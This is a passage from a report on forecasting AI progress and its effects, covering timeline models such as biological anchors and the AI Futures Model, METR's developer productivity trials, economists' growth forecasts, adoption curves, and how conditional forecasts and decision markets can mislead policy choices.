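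Sarma and colleagues caution that the 15–25 year pattern comes from limited data. Some recent forecasts also don't fit it. The Metaculus date was about 50 years away in 2020 and less than four years away in November 2026. The LEAP experts' forecast, at 24 years, still fits. The Metaculus forecasters have clearly responded to events, but this doesn't show their new date is right.

Long-range forecasts on other subjects have sometimes been accurate. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and found their overall accuracy quite high. But military equipment takes so long to develop that some of it may already have been in laboratories when the forecasters wrote. The long-range studies described earlier don't show how reliable such forecasts are in general either, since Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing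 subjects and Muehlhauser found many old forecasts too vague to judge. The problem is therefore more a lack of evidence than evidence that long-range forecasting fails.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, published in 2020, bases its forecast of when AGI will arrive on computing power. Cotra first estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 calculations a second, then estimated how many calculations it would take to train an AI system to do similar work.

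Biological estimates of the computation needed to train AGI differ widely. By age 32, a person has lived for about 10^9 seconds, and at roughly 10^15 calculations per second, the brain has done about 10^24 calculations. Evolution took something like 10^41, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Cotra gave weight to several anchors, most of them between these two, and then projected how fast cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would increase the computation a developer could afford. The forecast is the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount, and its median was about 2050.

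Suppose a developer can afford 10^27 calculations today and this amount, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. The developer could then meet a requirement of 10^30 calculations in 3 years, 10^35 in 8 years and 10^41 in 14 years. If the amount only triples each year, it would take about 6, 17 and 29 years.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Cotra's wide range of anchors partly allows for this, but it can't help if all the anchors are irrelevant. The inputs also went out of date quickly, because algorithmic progress and spending growth were both faster than Cotra had assumed. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses with newer data give central dates around 2030.

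### When AI speeds up AI research

In Cotra's model, progress does not speed up as AI takes over research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model includes that speedup. In his model, investment pays for more chips and researchers, which produce better AI, and that AI does some of the research, so the next improvement comes sooner. Davidson used the model mainly to estimate "takeoff" speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

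The increase in research output from automation depends heavily on the last few tasks that people still do. If AI does a share f of research tasks at almost no cost and the staff move to the rest, output rises by a factor of up to 1/(1 − f). The maximum is 2 when AI does 50% of tasks, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The real gain is smaller if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

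Even modest feedback can move a date by years. Suppose AGI is ten years away at today's pace. If the pace doubles every four years, that progress takes 5.8 years, and if it doubles every two, 4.3. Sarma and colleagues report that in Davidson's model, AI could go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing researchers within a few years under many assumptions. They think the model's main contribution is to make those assumptions explicit, since the answer depends largely on how quickly automation spreads.

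### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model combines these ideas. It simulates the growth of computing power and research staff, and estimates how much AI contributes to coding and to "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running. Better software raises the capability of the next AI system, which does more of the work. Each author chooses a range for every uncertain input, and thousands of runs with different values from these ranges produce a spread of dates.

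The hardest step is deciding how capable an Automated Coder must be. The first version used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon would be enough. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extends AI companies' revenue to a level the authors associate with automated coding. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the authors extend (uplift − 1), which they assume doubles at regular intervals. A simplified version is

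months remaining = d × log2((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's central estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Reaching the target then takes log2(19), or 4.2 doublings, which is about 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, starting from mid-August 2026.

| Change | Months remaining | Automated Coder |
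|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast date therefore shifts by more than two and a half years depending on how useful we assume AI is today. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The figures of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's follow-up trial with software developers, which probably understated the benefit of using AI.

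The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a blogger known as titotal published a detailed critique of an earlier model, which the AI Futures Project had built to support *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. The model gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 and the one after that 4.86. Infinitely many doublings would take 60 months in total (6/0.1).

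| Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 months | 25 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |

A starting time horizon about a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings. This delays the result by five years if doubling times stay constant, but by only 14 months if they shrink. Much of the result that appears to come from the data therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve. Titotal argued that neither theory nor past time horizons gave good reasons to assume shrinking doubling times.

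The model's defenders replied that forecasters have to use judgement when data are scarce, and that later doublings may be easier because someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. When another critic complained that the starting horizon hardly mattered, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, pointed out that the medians on the critic's own chart ranged from 2027 to 2035. These replies defend the assumption as reasonable, but a reader who doesn't already share it would learn little from the model's date.

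The group corrected some errors and then built the newer model. Lifland already distrusted the old model's date of December 2028 enough to give 2030 as a personal median. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. Less than a year later, the group was predicting an even harder milestone for 2027. A model with serious flaws can still give a more accurate date than its replacement, so one accurate date would not have resolved titotal's criticisms.

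### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because METR had reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which the group inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

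The forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their methods gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
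| Filter the full model | February 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues filtered the model by keeping only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Few runs qualified, so the February date depends on unusual combinations of inputs. Filtering also keeps the structure of a model that had just made a large error. They looked for the cause of that error but reached no firm conclusion.

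The 1.7 figure is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.3. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

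Tadepalli (2026) offers another explanation in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Doubling that computing power from its usual level could have sped up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so the two causes would probably appear together.

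Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates of the speed-up, which reached 12-fold in informal polls. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. However, OpenAI's question compared the latest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so this figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

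The most important objection for the date of AGI is that an AI system that is excellent at AI research may still lack the data to learn medicine or management. METR's evidence from Anthropic does not bear on this. Someone could accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect TED-AI much later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and argues that plans should work whether or not it arrives that year.

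### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters can also write down a whole path to AGI and check how closely events follow it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company that automates its coding and then its research during 2027. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. If AGI had a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 would be the most likely year, but there would still be an 80% chance that AGI didn't arrive then. One co-author suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

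In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that concrete details give people something to examine but make the whole story less likely. If a scenario had ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all ten coming true would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. Lifland and his coauthors therefore grade the pace of AI 2027 by dividing the actual speed of change by the predicted speed.

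*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) reports an overall result of about 65%. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best score on the software test SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the results. A plain average of the 15 predictions gave 75% and the median gave 84%. Because seven of the 15 were about computing power, the authors averaged by category instead. Progress in time horizons was 66% of the pace shown on a graph the authors had published, which contained an error, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of their original model that matched the scenario.

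By August, the estimate was 70–90%, and Kokotajlo's central figure was about 75%. The authors had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had been much too high, so the new estimate does not necessarily mean that progress had sped up. Some qualitative predictions also failed. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but China apparently had not done so. Revenue, however, was far ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

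Dividing the scenario's time to takeoff by the actual pace of progress gives a forecast date. In the scenario, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 32 months and begin in December 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and begin in August 2027. In February the authors thought slower growth in computing power and staff would delay takeoff to mid-2028. By November they estimated that AI's contribution to research, one of the measures furthest behind in February, was five months ahead of the scenario. Because progress can shift like this, it is risky to assume a steady pace.

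Grading can show that a scenario has gone badly wrong, and the authors deserve credit for making that possible. It can't produce a Brier score, because the scenario is one path without probabilities. Good marks so far are also weak evidence for the scenario's more dramatic part. Someone who expects progress to stall once AI has automated coding could have made similar predictions about revenue and test scores for 2025 and 2026. A better test would use measures on which the two views differ, such as whether AI improves as quickly at medicine and management as it does at AI research.

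## How should deployment and economic effects be forecast?

Even if finance and labour ministries knew exactly when AGI would arrive, they would not know when to expect faster growth or fewer jobs. The timing of both depends on deployment and transformation, the later stages described by Sarma and colleagues. Electrification's slow effect on factory output is a precedent for transformation, and ChatGPT's fast spread is a precedent for people first trying a product, so a forecaster needs to know which step a question is about before choosing a precedent.

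The gap between steps can be large even in software, where AI has spread fastest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a 2026 study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that AI tools, including autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, and releases by only 30%. Other parts of the work still depended on people, who became the bottleneck.

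The study estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra work by one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. If both have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output is

Y = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3),

where A is the work AI does and H is the work people do, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8 increases output by 24%. Raising it without limit increases output by only 26%, so a forecast of much better AI would barely change the forecast of output unless AI also took over the human part.

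### Adoption curves

The use of a new technology often grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. Forecasters usually describe this with a logistic curve:

y(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Here y is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the time when use reaches half the ceiling. While y is far below K, the curve is almost exponential, so early data contain little information about the ceiling.

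Three readings taken at equal intervals are enough to fit the curve. If u1, u2 and u3 are the values of 1/y, then

1/K = (u1u3 − u2²)/(u1 + u3 − 2u2).

If 1% of firms use an AI tool in the first year and 2% in the second, the forecast depends on a tiny difference in the third year's figure.

| Third-year reading | Ceiling | Forecast five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 13% | 13% |
| 3.8% | 20% | 18% |
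| 3.9% | 40% | 32% |
| 3.95% | 80% | 51% |

A reading of 4% would imply no ceiling. A survey of 1,000 firms has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points at this level, which is too large to distinguish any of these cases. Forecasters have to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, such as a count of the jobs in which the tool could be useful. For example, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that generative AI could do around half of the work in fairly well-paid occupations such as programming and engineering, and much less in manual jobs.

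AI companies' revenue does not fit a single logistic curve. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The percentage growth rate on a logistic curve falls from the beginning, but here it rose. Fitting a logistic curve to the first three figures gives a ceiling of minus $26 billion, which is meaningless.

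You and Bye suggest that the series may be several stacked S-curves. ChatGPT started one, and coding agents that became good enough in late 2025 may have started another. Revenue could level off soon if AI is not close to another such threshold, or keep accelerating if AI becomes able to automate other office work. A capability forecast is useful for a deployment question like this because it helps estimate whether another curve is about to begin.

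A close fit to past data does little to protect a forecast against such a change. Epoch AI found that simple exponential curves fitted both companies' revenue almost perfectly, with weak evidence that after July 2025 Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold per year. Anthropic's revenue then rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026, about as much growth as the slower trend implied for a whole year. The company had reportedly projected fourfold growth or less for 2026.

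Extrapolating without a ceiling is no better over long periods. According to You and Bye, revenue that kept tripling each year would match the present world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it shows that growth must slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

### Multiplying tasks by savings

Economists can also estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effect on individual tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) does this using a version of Hulten's theorem. In this version, the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) is roughly the share of tasks affected, weighted by their value, times the average cost saving on them.

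In an early draft, Acemoglu took tasks exposed to AI to be about 20% of the economy and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save about 27% of the labour cost of these tasks, and since labour was about 57% of their total cost, the overall saving was 15.4%. The result is

0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071,

or a gain of 0.71% over the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to under 0.55%, because the available experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while many of the remaining tasks are harder. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out how small this is. A gain of 0.71 percentage points every year would have been plausible, in the blogger's view, but Acemoglu's estimate is only 0.07 points a year.

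Because the inputs multiply, moderate changes to each of them add up to a very different answer.

| Assumption changed | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Companies automate half of the exposed tasks | 1.5% |
| AI can help with 40% of tasks | 1.4% |
| AI saves half of the labour cost | 1.3% |
| All three | 5.7% |

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity also differ. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu with different inputs and estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, or 5–14% over a decade. A study for the OECD that models AI's effects across the whole economy implies gains of about 2.5–6%.

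The more basic criticism is that the formula omits some of AI's effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although just making research more dependent on computing could double the rate of productivity growth. If total factor productivity grew 2% a year instead of 1%, it would be 10% higher after a decade than otherwise. Changing the estimated savings on existing tasks would not capture this, because better research raises the growth rate instead of providing a one-time gain.

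The share of exposed tasks also goes out of date. Aghion and Bunel relied on ratings of what GPT-4 could do with additional software, and much better models have since replaced it. The calculation therefore seems most useful for estimating what a fixed level of AI capability would eventually be worth. A planner can repeat it for each capability forecast, raising the share of exposed tasks to match, and look for better evidence on the input that changes the answer most.

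### Trials with real workers

The estimates of savings in these calculations come largely from experiments. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known experiments, METR's trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, contrary to nearly everyone's expectations.

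Before the tasks were assigned, the developers forecast how long each one would take with and without AI. Economists and machine learning specialists, who knew the trial's design, also forecast the result. For a task that takes 60 minutes without AI, the answers are:

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 |
| Machine learning specialists' forecast | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | 46 |
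| Developers' estimate after the study | 48 |
| Measured | 71 |

Earlier research may have misled the experts. In one trial, AI made developers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. Studies of real work had found increases of 14–51% in measures such as lines of code, but AI can raise such measures by writing longer code that does the same thing. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took.

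The trial was small, and its 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, several of them specific to people who know a large, demanding project very well. They warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help. Even after AI had slowed them down, developers still believed it had saved them 20% of their time, and this may be the more lasting result. Forecasters should therefore be wary of surveys in which staff estimate their own speed-up.

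METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new recruits was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates the overall speed-up at 6%, and at 5% to 25% in different contexts.

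By then, many developers did not want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour (the first trial had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 60% of the time on 30% of them and 5% on the rest. The true average saving is 21.5%, but a trial would measure only 5% if developers withheld all the tasks with large savings.

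Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that the trial gave only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and it is considering shorter, more intensive trials and fixed tasks.

Company records don't depend on volunteers, but they usually measure quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as useful as before, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. Most of the extra code in the GitHub study never led to extra releases, which is a reason for caution.

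### What economists expect

No experiment can cover a whole economy, so forecasters must use judgement to extrapolate from tasks to national statistics. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average. They first forecast the American economy based on everything they believed, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

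The economists' median forecasts were as follows. Growth rates are annual averages over about five years.

| Measure | 2025 | 2030, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

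The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress but expected growth to stay close to its recent rate. Economists most often explained this by saying that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, the economists' growth forecast for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected.

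Economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14%. If growth by 2050 is 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% overall, and we treat these medians as averages, growth in the other scenarios must be about 2.3%. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then raise expected growth only to about 2.9%. Someone who expects 10% growth must therefore disagree with these economists about how AI affects growth, as well as about how fast AI will progress.

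Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI contributed more to the variation in long-run forecasts than disagreement about how quickly such AI would arrive. The economists' ranges for the rapid scenario were correspondingly wide. Their median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth by 2050 were 1% and 7%, and their pooled forecasts gave about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force.

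Only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted for the panel completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for region and experience changed the results little. The conditional forecasts for 2050 differ by about 10 million American workers between the slow and rapid scenarios, but AI might not cause the whole difference, because worlds with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways too.

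### The record so far

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high. The combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic also mixes two ways of counting sales through cloud providers. OpenAI records only its share of the customer's payment, while Anthropic records all of it, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

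LEAP's expert panel forecast the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. The median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page on the prediction site Manifold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the public expected only 10% by 2030. Todd puts the actual share at 5.7% at the end of 2025.

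The experts' adoption forecast was too low because the starting figure they saw for late 2024 was 2% instead of about 4.1%. They seem to have expected the share to double in about a year, but it rose by only about 40%. A logistic curve through 4.1% and 5.7%, taken as a year apart, gives about 16% at the end of 2030 if the ceiling is 20% of working hours, and 25% if it is 100%, so LEAP's forecast of 18% is still plausible.

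Most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or total employment by now, and Todd finds that none had appeared by October 2026. This is consistent with the record revenue, because $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world economy. The forecasters' accuracy is weak evidence of skill, since anyone who predicted no change would also have been right. A modest effect would be hard to detect. The computing boom of the late 1990s added perhaps 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and an ordinary recession could hide an effect of that size.

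Effects on particular groups may appear earlier. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar falls in Denmark, but the falls were not closely linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused them.

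Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of recent hires at 15 large technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panellists attributed the low share to AI, and others to the wider economy. A forecaster can predict the share well without knowing its cause, but a minister deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know the cause.

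### The case of call centres

Call centres are a useful example because chatbots can already answer many customers' questions. Suppose that worldwide employment in call centres has fallen by 5% in three years, or a little under 2% a year. At that rate, it would fall by about 8% over the next five years, which is a reasonable starting point for a forecast.

A worldwide figure can hide large differences between countries. If half the workers were in rich countries, where employment fell by 16%, and half in poorer ones, where it rose by 6%, the total would fall by only 5%. Unemployment figures can hide losses too, because they don't count people who leave a call centre for a job that pays less.

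Even if such a decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, that would not show how much of it AI caused. Companies might also have moved work abroad, improved their websites or hired too many people a few years earlier. Comparing firms that adopted chatbots early with similar firms that did not would help. However, struggling firms might adopt chatbots because they already planned to cut staff.

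A forecaster can make the problem more manageable by splitting staffing into parts. The number of workers needed is proportional to the number of enquiries, the share that people handle and the time each one takes. Suppose that by 2030 AI resolves 30% of enquiries, cheaper service leads customers to make 10% more of them, and the harder ones left for people take 15% longer. Staffing would then be

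0.70 × 1.10 × 1.15 ≈ 0.89

of its earlier level, a fall of 11% instead of 30%. An adoption curve can supply the share that AI resolves, and call records can supply the other two. If the forecast turns out wrong, the same records will show which part was responsible.

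## How can the effect of a policy be forecast?

To judge whether a tax on chatbots would save call-centre jobs, a minister needs two forecasts of the number of those jobs in 2030, one with the tax and one without. A single forecast isn't enough, however accurate it is, and only one of the two can ever be checked against what happens. People and AI systems can easily supply both, but asking for them in the obvious way can make a useful law look harmful.

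### Observing a law and imposing one

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if we observe another, while a causal forecast gives the probability if someone deliberately brings the other event about. If the events are an incident and a law, statisticians write these as P(incident | law) and P(incident | do(law)).

Suppose a parliament is considering a law that would require outside tests of new AI models. A scare, such as a widely reported near-miss, would make the parliament more likely to pass it. The scare would also be a sign that a serious incident was more likely.

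| | Scare (30% chance) | No scare (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of an incident without the law | 30% | 6% |
| Risk of an incident with the law | 20% | 4% |

The law cuts the risk by a third in both columns. It has a 38% chance of passing (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20), and 63.2% of the cases in which it passes follow a scare. Only 9.7% of the cases without a law do. The conditional forecasts are therefore

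with the law: 0.632 × 20% + 0.368 × 4% ≈ 14.1%

without the law: 0.097 × 30% + 0.903 × 6% ≈ 8.3%.

Both numbers are correct, but someone who compared them would think that the law raised the risk by 70%. For a causal forecast, the chance of a scare has to stay at 30% on both sides, because imposing the law does not change whether there has been a scare:

law imposed: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 4% = 8.8%

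law blocked: 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 6% = 13.2%.

In an example from FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the company asked Claude Opus 5 about the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model put it at 62% if the United States paused the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it did not. It gave the pause only a 1.5% chance, and explained that politicians would change course so suddenly only after a shock. These forecasts may be a good answer to the question as asked, but they would badly mislead a legislator deciding how to vote.

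One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of background conditions, as in the two columns above, and then combine them. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI forecaster. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The forecaster still has to think of the scare to include it. Including too many conditions also causes errors. For example, if the law works by reducing the number of untested models on sale, a forecaster who holds that number fixed will wrongly find that the law has no effect.

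To forecast a decision's effects, FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide and to forecast the outcome under each option. The company thinks this works when one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A charity awarding a grant usually meets all four conditions, but a parliament seldom does, because hundreds of members vote, the bill may take years and a later parliament can repeal it. FutureSearch has a published record on ordinary questions, but its evidence for the causal forecasts is mostly that their reasoning looks sensible.

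### Decision markets

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson described how markets could inform decisions, such as whether to pass a law. Traders buy and sell two sets of contracts that pay $1 each if, say, a serious AI incident happens. One set counts only if the law passes and the other only if it fails, and traders get their money back on the set that doesn't count. The government compares the two prices. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy".

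In the example above, the contracts would cost 14.1 cents with the law and 8.3 cents without it, so a government that followed the prices would reject a law that works. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight uses two coins to argue that this problem would remain even if the prices automatically determined the decision and a scare could no longer influence politicians. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Contracts on each coin pay $1 for heads, but the organiser flips only the coin whose contracts cost more when trading ends, and refunds the money bet on the other.

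Coin A is the better choice given what is known now. But a trader who expects others to find out the truth about coin B should pay more for B, because its price will rise and the trader will profit if it always lands heads, while the price will fall and the trader will get a refund if it always lands tails. Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the truth a day before the market closed. Until then, they priced B far above A. The prices were right by the close, but Dynomight notes that they could stay wrong to the end if nobody knew when the market would close.

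Hanson agrees in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices in both cases are badly biased. But he attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the prices and before the decision, and he thinks organisers can avoid this in practice. He proposes announcing the time of the decision, reading the prices just before it and letting people with inside information trade. If the date is uncertain, the organiser can run a new market before each possible date, with waiting as a third option. This seems workable for a company board choosing a chief executive, but it is harder to imagine for a parliament, where members would be betting on the results of their own votes.

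A more reliable fix is to leave some decisions to chance. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues explain that nobody can score a forecast about an option the decision-maker rejected, so experts may gain by misstating their beliefs to steer the choice. They prove that a market whose prices guide the decision gives strict incentives for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser can then offer larger payments for forecasts about unlikely options. If an option has a 5% chance of being chosen, paying 20 times the usual reward when it is chosen keeps the expected reward the same. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision-maker must sometimes carry out an option that looks worse. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes an exception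 to the need for chance when people report at the same time without seeing each other's answers, but this excludes ordinary markets, where traders can see the price.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less disruptive lottery that cancels 5% of the changes a government would otherwise have made. One of his readers asked whether the contracts would have to count only when the lottery made the decision, and the scare example shows that they would. If parliament cancelled 5% of its testing laws at random, the risk after a cancellation would be 0.632 × 30% + 0.368 × 6%, or 21.2%, compared with 14.1% where the law stood, which correctly shows that the law cuts the risk by a third. If the contracts instead counted whenever there was no law, for whatever reason, their price would rise only from 8.3 to 8.7 cents, and the law would still look harmful.

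A lottery would cancel the law in only 1.9% of cases (0.38 × 0.05), so traders would have to tie up money in contracts that are nearly always refunded. Most governments also wouldn't let a lottery cancel a safety law, but they might let one decide which companies inspectors visit first.

### Conditional forecasts about AI risk

The most detailed conditional study of an AI risk is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. These were the specialists' median estimates.

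| Condition | Risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material and controls on AI models to prevent misuse. If the last two rows are right, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That figure covers both together, so a government that could adopt only one would need a separate estimate.

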